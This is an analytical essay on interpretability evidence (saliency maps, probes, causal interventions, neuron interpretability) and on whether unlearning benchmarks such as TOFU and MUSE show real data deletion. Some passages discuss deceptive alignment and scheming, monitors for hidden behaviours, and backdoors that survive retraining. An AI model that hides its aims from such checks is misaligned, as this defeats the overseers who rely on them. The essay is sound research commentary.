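Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to separate this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Saliency maps dominated interpretability research on images at the time. A 2021 paper from Anthropic, which Olah had joined by then, compared the new approach to recovering readable source code from a finished program.

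Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use by 2024. The narrowest requires researchers to explain a network's output by the causal mechanisms inside it. For example, a language model that reads "ABABA" tends to predict "B" next. Components called induction heads locate an earlier "A" and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, and by that standard induction heads are only part of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a similarly strict definition, under which an explanation must refer to real entities within the network, give a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions.

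Under the second meaning, any study of a model's internals counts as mechanistic. The remaining two meanings describe people more than methods. "Mechanistic" can refer to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about AI risk, or to all interpretability research on language models. These different meanings led to some odd classifications. A popular 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. Even saliency methods, which Olah had coined the term to exclude, later became part of the mechanistic toolbox.

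A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, warns newcomers that the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has changed. According to the post, the term used to mean reverse-engineering a network and now covers any technique that uses internals to understand or predict behaviour. People call the older project "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter thought it perverse to use the term for probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another replied with a link to the posters from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

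The post's main example is an old claim that mechanistic interpretability would allow researchers to detect *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. In the older sense of the term, this claim depends on translating the model's whole computation into understandable steps, which is very difficult. If researchers could do that, they could find the steps that make good behaviour depend on being in training, without needing earlier examples of a deceptive system.

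In the newer sense, the same sentence could refer to a small classifier that reads activations and was trained on examples of honest and dishonest answers. Such a classifier is much easier to build, but it depends on having the right examples, and nobody can easily collect labelled examples of a system that successfully hides its aims. The classifier's success or failure at recognising false statements would therefore be poor evidence for or against the claim in its older sense.

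The meaning of "scheming" has shifted too. In 2023 the term meant roughly the same as deceptive alignment, but a well-known 2024 study applied it to models that use underhand means to pursue a goal given in the prompt. A report today that "mechanistic interpretability detects scheming" could therefore differ from the older claim in both method and target. The post's author considers both changes reasonable and names nobody who was misled by them. The post is good evidence that the terms have drifted, but it offers only a warning that evidence could be misapplied as a result.

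### Explanations that ignore the model

Researchers have documented misapplied evidence more directly for saliency maps. People had often judged these maps by eye. If a model labelled a picture as a bird and the map showed a bird's outline, the explanation seemed to work.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed essentially the same, even for a completely random network.

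In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of them. The network could do this only by memorising, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Visual inspection turned out to be a poor way to judge the maps. With a method called integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the map's positive and negative values had lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps. Viewers were mistaking the structure of the photograph for the classifier's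 reasoning.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the pictures used. It tested methods on pictures that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one. So the method's maps can depend on the model, and failing the 2018 tests doesn't show that the method is unreliable on every task. Passing them doesn't prove that a map is correct either, because the correct map is usually unknown.

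Adebayo and colleagues cite a project that used Guided Backpropagation to find shadows in ultrasound images, but they don't report that this misled a doctor or hurt a patient.

### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict some property from another model's activations. A probe that can tell nouns from verbs doesn't prove that the larger model represents the difference, because the probe may have learned the task by itself.

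In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used activations from ELMo, an early language model, and a standard set of sentences labelled with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The probe can only succeed at this task by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

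| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is very weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

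Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model being probed. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words were easier to recognise there.

Other researchers accepted the need for a control but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the control unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomised model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't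 isolate the effect of either. Even so, a high score on real labels is weak evidence when the same probe can also fit random ones.

Some current work uses better controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a given internal state would lead a language model to succeed. A probe could score well just by detecting where in the text the state came from, because some positions have higher success rates. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the states contain readable information about success, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing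 the activations.

### More than one causal account

Researchers test a causal account of a network by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose they think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the activations they think hold the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If they are right, the network should then output 9 + 3 = 12. The share of these interventions that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. In the strict version that *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out, the prediction must hold for every pair of inputs.

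This test is much harder than looking at a picture or training a probe, but several accounts of the same network can still pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several *circuits*, or subsets of the network, that each reproduced its behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

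Larger networks raise a further problem. Researchers usually don't expect a quantity such as "the first sum" to be confined to a few units, so they use a mathematical translation to find it in the activations before they make the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable translation always exists under mild assumptions, which are roughly that the network gives the right answers, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and loses no information between layers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes from this that if any translation is allowed, every network implements every algorithm. In experiments, flexible translations produced matches even in networks that couldn't do the task.

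As with probes, a sufficiently flexible translation can supply the structure that researchers think they have discovered. Restricting the translation makes the test informative again, but the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and the swaps can't justify it.

The toy networks of 2025 left open whether real language models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines models from three families on questions in ordinary language, testing every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report. In one of its studies, two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting their values to zero and replacing them with values from another input, gave completely opposite results for the same neurons. Both methods are called interventions, so researchers who claim that certain neurons "cause" an answer have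 to say which one they used.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter that several accounts fit. A developer correcting one kind of error may need only an account that predicts the correction's effect. It matters more to someone who wants to know what the model will do in an untested situation, because accounts that fit every test so far may predict different behavior there.

A correct account can also be useless to a reader. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, under its formal definition, any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself. People also need an account they can understand. In late 2026, researchers disagreed about how close they were to having one.

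### Does a neuron have one meaning?

A *neuron* in a language model computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to what later layers receive. For several years most researchers thought interpreting individual neurons was hopeless, because the same neuron often responded to unrelated things. In a 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

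Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative. A neuron that turns positive for one subject and negative for another counts as two poles with one job each, but it would have two jobs if whole neurons were counted instead.

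The estimate also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, but a reader who knew only the finished neuron might reasonably count two. Weak responses also complicate the count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds faintly to steam engines.

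Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion with a different definition. Their definition considers both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, but judged by its contribution it does one thing, provided that adding the same name counts as one thing when the name refers to both a program and a person.

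Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. The count depends on the J-lens, the tool they used to translate a neuron's contribution into words. A month earlier, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data can corrupt the J-lens, and proposed an improved version.

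A third definition of "interpretable" is that a short description lets somebody predict what a neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents write such descriptions. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom mentions a subject as specific as the Titanic or anything close to it. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do have several meanings.

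They also found that a model could do without most of its neurons at any given moment. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the layers they tested raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models of different sizes needed if the same rise in error was allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each *token* (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

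Every neuron in a large model could have a clear description without anyone being able to follow the calculation behind a single word of its output. In Lipton's terms, the model would be decomposable but not simulatable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply on LessWrong, returns to the original aim of anticipating unexpected behaviour, including in models that don't exist yet. A description that works on ordinary text may not hold in the unusual situations that matter most for that aim.

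The dispute is partly empirical. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. That is a large change under a single standard, and it is evidence against the view that the network mixed concepts because it lacked space. It doesn't show whether someone who understands the neurons can predict what the model will do.

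### What partial understanding can support

Many tools are useful long before anyone understands the whole model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in publicly available models and used them to flag harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in fine-tuned models.

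These results support claims like "these neurons catch more harmful text of this kind than keyword search does, in these models". A developer can check that claim without a theory of how the model works, and a monitor with a known error rate may well be worth running. The results don't support the claim that a model with no flagged behaviour has no hidden behaviours. An auditor who finds planted behaviours has shown that the tool can find some of them, but we don't know what share of unplanted behaviours it would find.

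Partial understanding is sometimes enough to refute a claim. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. To conclude this, they had to find traces of the knowledge in the network, but they didn't have to explain the rest of the network. If they had found no traces, the knowledge might still have been somewhere they hadn't looked.

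## Have benchmarks been reused for claims they do not test?

Researchers usually run a benchmark to check whether an unlearning method worked. They rarely search the network for traces of the removed knowledge the way Shone and Dunlap did. A benchmark's questions are easy to download and reuse, but researchers who reuse them can leave out the comparison needed to interpret the score.

Benchmarks have been reused for claims they do not test, but few cases are documented, and the best-known accusation is only partly right. Unlearning is a good field to check because some of its benchmarks came with a retrained reference model and others never had one.

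### Four benchmarks for unlearning

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, names TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE as the main benchmarks in current evaluation. It concludes that all four measure output suppression well but can't certify that a model has lost the knowledge, because a determined attacker might still recover it. The warning is fair, but the four benchmarks differ in what they compare a model with.

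| Benchmark | What the model should lose | What testers score | Retrained reference? | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | How strongly the model prefers true answers to false ones | Yes | Data deletion, as far as one statistic can show |
| MUSE, privacy leakage | News articles or the Harry Potter novels | Success of a membership inference attack | Yes | Data deletion, as far as one attack can show |
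| MUSE, memorisation | The same texts | Overlap with the original text or the correct answers | Not in the score | Output suppression |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | Responses to several kinds of probe | No | Output suppression under those probes |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber-security | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No | Output suppression on those questions |

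Yoon and colleagues describe RWKU as a test of how robustly a model suppresses knowledge. It includes fill-in-the-blank prompts, ordinary questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts, so a good score is better evidence of suppression than a good score on a plain question-and-answer test. But neither RWKU nor WMDP provides a comparison model that never learned the target knowledge. WMDP also targets a subject area instead of a defined part of the training data, so nobody could say exactly what to leave out when retraining.

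Shankar and colleagues argue that suppression is least adequate against hazardous knowledge and backdoors, and that only equivalence to a retrained model would be a meaningful defence. If they are right, the benchmark for the most dangerous knowledge offers one of the weaker kinds of evidence. Even their standard may be too low, because Goel and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining when the developer had found only some of the corrupted pictures.

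*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of evidence in one benchmark. It measures verbatim memorisation by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking how much of the real continuation it reproduces. It measures knowledge by asking questions about the text and comparing the replies with the correct answers. A lower score counts as better on both measures, regardless of what a retrained model would score.

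They measure privacy leakage differently. They run a membership inference attack on the altered model and on a retrained one, and calculate

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{altered}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The AUC summarises how well the attack separates forget-set texts from similar texts that the model was not trained on, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose the attack scores 0.5 on the retrained model. A score of 0.8 on the altered model then gives a leakage of 0.6, and a score of 0.2 gives −0.6. Both are failures. The negative leakage means that the forgotten texts look even less like training data than the texts the model was not trained on, which reveals that someone tried to remove them.

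Most of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested reduced memorisation to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. A developer could therefore call several of these methods successful by quoting only the memorisation scores, even though nearly all of them would have to be rejected for data deletion.

The memorisation scores are based on ROUGE and share its weakness, that a method can look better than the retrained model. This could easily happen in the Harry Potter test, where the model may keep pages from a fan wiki about the series, because a model retrained on those pages might well answer some questions about the novels.

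### How TOFU compares two models

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted full control over what a model could know about the benchmark's subject, so they had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. In a trial set of 50, most authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and many book titles contained words like "echoes" and "shadows". To make the final set more varied, they specified attributes such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations, and took words for the titles from a catalogue of real books.

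They then fine-tuned a language model on all 4,000 questions and answers. The reference model is the same original model fine-tuned on everything except the forget set. Producing it takes little compute because nobody has to repeat the main training, but a good score then applies only to facts that the model learned in a short final stage from one known source. Most deletion requests to a large company would concern facts scattered through the main training data.

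To compare the altered model with the reference model, Maini and colleagues use the *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, it is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_j|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer and $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ are five wrong answers in a similar form. The exponents adjust for length, since longer answers are less probable. For example, one question is about what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct paraphrase is that her primary genre is historical fiction, and one wrong answer replaces historical fiction with romance. If the length-adjusted probabilities are 0.8 for the correct paraphrase and 0.2 on average for the wrong answers, the ratio is 0.25. A model with no information about the answer should give a ratio nearer 1.

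The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning can inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The paraphrase can also help detect when a model no longer reproduces the sentence but still assigns the fact a higher probability than the alternatives.

The altered model and the reference model each produce one truth ratio for every question in the forget set. Maini and colleagues compare the two collections with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value $x$, the test takes the share of each model's ratios that are no larger than $x$, and it looks for the widest gap between those shares:

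$$D = \sup_x \left|F_{\text{altered}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|.$$

The test turns $D$ into a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this wide if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value *forget quality*. They regard the altered model as distinguishable from the reference when forget quality is below 0.05.

The test behaved sensibly when checked on reference models, each fine-tuned with a different number of authors left out. Comparing these models with each other on data that none of them should know gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing a model that had seen all the authors with a reference model gave about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. The four simple unlearning methods tested did poorly. None reached 0.05 even on the smallest forget set, and doubling the number of passes through the data didn't help.

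A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, and with few questions it can easily miss one. The smallest forget set has 40 questions and the largest has 400. With $n$ questions per model and a gap of $D$, the formula in Maini and colleagues' paper reduces to roughly $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$. A gap of 0.2 therefore gives a forget quality of about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. The altered model is equally far from the reference in both cases, yet it comfortably passes the first test and fails the second. Forget quality can therefore rank methods on the same forget set, but it can't be used to compare distances across sets.

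Maini and colleagues excluded two things from the scope of their TOFU benchmark: the removal of bad behaviours, which they treated as a separate field, and methods that only change the prompt, which they said give no real privacy under the right to be forgotten. Someone who cites a TOFU score as evidence about either is using it outside its stated scope.

### Dropping the reference on purpose

Yoon and colleagues object that several later papers apply TOFU without its retrained reference model and judge a model by whether it still reproduces the answers. They cite two such papers.

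*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reuses a benchmark for a claim the benchmark does not test. The paper scores forgetting by "forget efficacy", which is 1 minus the average of five measures on the forget set, including ROUGE, the probability of the correct answer, and how often the correct answer follows from what the model wrote. The score does not compare the unlearned model with the reference model.

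Yuan and colleagues examined such a model, and its answers about authors it had never seen still had an average ROUGE of 0.41. Asked about the parents of the invented writer Hsiao Yun-Hwa, it said the father was a makeup artist and the mother was a research scientist. The correct answer was that the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed. A wrong answer like this can share many words with the right one, because the question largely determines how the answer is worded.

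Their own method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about every next word when the subject is in the forget set. Its ROUGE was between 0.03 and 0.05. On this measure alone, the retrained model would score 0.59 and the new method about 0.96. These results show the reversal that Yoon and colleagues describe, in which the reference model looks worse at forgetting.

Yuan and colleagues openly defend their choice, arguing that retraining is costly, that nobody can find every document about a given subject, and that a retrained model behaves unpredictably. They also dislike their retrained model's answers about the forgotten authors, 74% of which GPT-4o judged to be hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradicted the facts. A person who had asked for deletion might find the chatbot inventing a biography for them, and might have to publish the true facts to correct it.

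That is a good argument for suppressing a model's output, and many people who ask for deletion would probably prefer silence to invention. But it does not make suppression evidence of deletion. Yuan and colleagues partly respect this difference, since their first goal is that the model should reveal nothing from the forget set. However, they also motivate the work with the right to be forgotten, and they prefer changing parameters to adding filters because they think this suits that right better. A reader who starts from the legal motivation could easily expect more than forget efficacy can support.

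Another of their methods teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors while still answering questions about the others. On the largest forget set, its ROUGE score fell to 0.04. But when testers supplied the correct answer one token at a time, the model still gave each next token an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.89 for authors it was supposed to remember. Some of that 0.70 comes from predictable wording, which a retrained model would also predict. The figure doesn't prove that the facts survived, but it shows that refusals may reveal little about what remains in the model, and a tester who looked only at refusals would miss this.

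### Keeping the reference and judging by something else

The accusation fits the second paper less well. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, studied deletion requests that arrive one after another, as when users of a website close their accounts. In their main TOFU experiment, the model had to forget four authors at a time, in five rounds. They report forget quality, which they define as a comparison with a retrained model, for every method in every round, so they didn't omit the reference.

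The researchers treat a ROUGE score of about 0.35 on the forget set as sufficient forgetting, a threshold they attribute to Maini and colleagues. Their method succeeds by that standard. Their own forget quality results suggest otherwise, but they mostly ignore those results in their verdict.

| Round | ROUGE on the forgotten authors | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.0020 |
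| 3 | 0.368 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.00013 |
| 5 | 0.331 | 0.011 |

Every p-value is below 0.05, so TOFU's test distinguished the altered model from a retrained one after every round. The results do support another claim in the paper, that the method preserves the model's other abilities unusually well. The combined score for those abilities fell from 0.52 to 0.45 over the five rounds, while a well-known competing method ended at 0.18.

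The threshold of 0.35 is also doubtful for Phi-1.5, the small language model used in the results above. Maini and colleagues measured its ROUGE before it was trained on any of the invented authors and found a score of 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the larger Llama-2-7B. A Phi model never trained on these authors would therefore seem not to have forgotten enough. The exact gap is uncertain because the two groups may have calculated ROUGE slightly differently, as their scores for the fully trained model also differ. But a fixed threshold can't replace measuring how a model scores without training on the authors.

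Wuerkaixi and colleagues also removed each of their method's three components in turn. In the last round, these removals raised forget quality from 0.011 to 0.25, 0.57 and 0.79, well past the threshold, but made the model's other abilities worse. The researchers discuss the loss of ability and conclude that the components help. Someone who wanted to delete data would have seen a trade-off and might have preferred one of the reduced versions.

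Part of the trouble may be their goal, which is to eliminate the influence of a dataset "along with any related generative capabilities". The first half is data deletion, while the second resembles behaviour removal. Because the goal combines the two, forget quality and low ROUGE can each look like reasonable evidence of success, even when they conflict.

The same paper has a clearer case of a missing reference. Its main results for the Harry Potter novels include ROUGE and a membership inference score, with lower treated as better for both. Lee and colleagues had compared their membership attack scores with those of a retrained model because a score can be too low as well as too high. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the method with the lowest score is the best or has overshot.

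### Faults in the reference test

A researcher might reasonably drop TOFU's test because it can be misleading. Maini and colleagues noticed that a model producing gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Its truth ratios can then resemble those of the reference model, giving it a high forget quality even though the two models are very different. They expected the second half of the benchmark to catch this, because such a model should also do badly on questions about the authors whose details it was meant to retain.

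Yuan and colleagues found a case where that safeguard is unlikely to work. With their uncertainty method, the model produces nonsense only about the forgotten authors and keeps most of its other abilities. They measured forget quality after each pass through the largest forget set.

| Passes | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000000002 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.000000000000007 |
| 4 | 0.0000000000007 |
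| 5 | 0.00000000000000002 |

After the second pass, the model passed the test while answering a question about an author's parents with a string of random fragments. Its answers after later passes were just as meaningless, but it failed the test. The probabilities seem to have fallen steadily and briefly crossed the reference model's level on the way down. A developer who tried several stopping points and reported the best one could find such a crossing and present it as successful deletion.

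Their second objection is weaker. Another method reached a forget quality of 0.92 on the smallest forget set, but the correct answer still followed from the model's output for 27.5% of the questions (11 of 40). Yuan and colleagues call this insufficient unlearning. To tell whether those 11 answers are leaks, we need to know how many questions a model never trained on the authors would get right by guessing, so the objection depends on the reference model it is meant to discredit.

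A method may match the reference model well without deleting the targeted knowledge. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives (2024)* reports a forget quality of 0.99, almost the maximum, on the smallest TOFU set. On the larger sets, its method also came closest to the retrained model's ROUGE, while competing methods scored far lower and mostly produced nonsense. The paper uses the benchmark properly, but Yoon and colleagues classify the method as an inference-time intervention, so anyone with a copy of the parameters still has the original model, including what it learned about TOFU's invented authors.

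So a reference model determines only what the unlearned model is compared with, and the claim still needs a threat model. In a 2024 paper on guardrail baselines, Thaker and colleagues found that simple prompts and filters performed comparably to fine-tuning on unlearning tests. Prompts and filters leave the model's weights alone, so a good score on these tests doesn't show that anything in the model changed.

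In a 2025 position paper, Thaker and colleagues argued that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They made small, harmless changes to the test questions of several popular benchmarks, for example by linking information the model was supposed to forget with information it should keep. Models then produced some of the supposedly removed facts, and some models turned out to have lost more of their other knowledge than the original test had shown. This is stronger evidence than an argument about definitions, because it shows models passing a test and then failing a slightly different test of the same claim.

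*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, a 2025 paper by Cho and colleagues, mainly criticises the use of fixed reference answers and classifiers as references. It recommends comparing the whole range of a model's responses with those of a model that never saw the data, and Yoon and colleagues cite it in support of doing so. "Reference" evidently has two senses in this literature as well, and a hurried reader could conclude from the title that the paper opposes the retrained references it recommends.

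A reference model can also be the wrong one to compare against. Abdullah X's replay method reproduces a training run with chosen examples blanked out. Abdullah X applied it to TOFU, leaving out 400 of the 4,000 questions, and the result exactly matched a separately run reference model across roughly 1.5 billion stored values. Abdullah X then scored the models with OpenUnlearning, a software collection of unlearning methods, benchmarks and metrics, but drew no conclusion from the scores about how deletion had changed the model's behaviour. The standard TOFU reference model came from a different training run, and there was none from a matching run. Few developers who already had proof of deletion would be so cautious about a benchmark score.

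### Adoption, citation and misuse

Nine months after TOFU appeared, Yuan and colleagues called it widely adopted and cited five later papers that used it. In December 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners (2025)* described it as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Both descriptions come from people who had just chosen to use the benchmark, so they are decent evidence that it is popular but don't show how people use it.

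Some descriptions of TOFU omit its comparison with a retrained model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* says researchers use TOFU to test whether a model has erased the target knowledge, preserved other knowledge and become resistant to extraction. Lee and colleagues credit TOFU with covering knowledge memorisation and the preservation of other abilities, but not privacy leakage, although Maini and colleagues had explicitly interpreted low forget quality as a sign of leakage. A newcomer relying on either description could use TOFU without the reference model and not know that the benchmark included one.

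Citation counts can't show how often this happens, because a paper may cite a benchmark without running it, as Yoon and colleagues do with all four, or cite it only to criticise it. Download counts can't either, because a careful group may download the data many more times than a careless one. Papers that do run a benchmark may also use it properly. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs (2024)*, for example, plots how its models change during unlearning and judges them by whether they approach the model fine-tuned only on the data to be kept, as TOFU's designers intended.

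Studies of benchmarks in general give reason to expect that some have been reused for claims they do not test, but these studies don't measure that directly. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, by Bernard Koch and colleagues, traced the use of datasets in machine learning from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers working on one task often adopted datasets that others had built for a different one. Such borrowing can be sound, and the study didn't judge whether each borrowed dataset suited the new claim.

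Andrew Bean and colleagues came closer in their 2025 review, *Measuring What Matters*, in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. They found widespread weaknesses in how designers defined concepts, chose tasks and scored results, and only about 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. But they reviewed benchmarks as their designers presented them, so TOFU could do well in such a review even if another paper used it without its reference model.

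*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety. The study shows that this would be easy with several popular benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how many companies or researchers have done it.

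### What a count would require

To find out how common the problem is in unlearning, someone would have to draw a random sample of papers and record what each one claims, how it measures success, and which reference model, if any, its conclusion depends on. Shankar and colleagues have published search terms for four databases of research papers, and running those searches would produce most of the list to sample from. Two people should classify each paper independently, because many papers state their goal loosely.

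Applied to the four TOFU papers whose methods appear above, the classification might look like this.

| Paper | Stated goal | Main evidence of forgetting | Role of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Reveal nothing from the forget set | Forget efficacy | Rejected as a standard |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Eliminate the data's influence and related capabilities | ROUGE near 0.35 | Reported, but not decisive |
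| *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* | Unlearn knowledge of invented writers | Forget quality and closeness in ROUGE | Decisive |
| *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* | Unlearn all information about the chosen authors | Forget quality | Decisive |

Two of the four papers judge forgetting by something other than the retrained model, but this proportion can't be generalized to the field, because Yoon and colleagues had picked out those two for criticism. The table also shows that a coder who asked only a yes-or-no question about the reference model would misclassify Wuerkaixi and colleagues. The last two papers state goals that mention knowledge or information, which could mean behaviour removal, but their evidence concerns data deletion. In TOFU, behaviour removal and data deletion nearly coincide, because the invented facts about an author come only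 from the forget set, so a coder should probably not count this as a mismatch. On real data, the mismatch could be serious.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many papers support a claim of data deletion with evidence of suppression alone. The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen papers did this, the true share would probably be between about 12% and 28%. That would be precise enough to show whether the practice is occasional or normal, which the examples collected so far can't show.

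## Has loose terminology affected peer review?

A loose term can make it harder for peer reviewers to tell whether a paper's evidence supports its claim. Researchers might say they have unlearned a customer's records and offer as evidence that the model refuses to repeat them. A reviewer who works on chatbot safety may find the refusals convincing and recommend acceptance, even though the title suggests that the data was deleted. Conversely, if the researchers promised only refusals, a reviewer who works on privacy may still demand a comparison with a retrained model, and the researchers may spend weeks on an experiment irrelevant to their claim.

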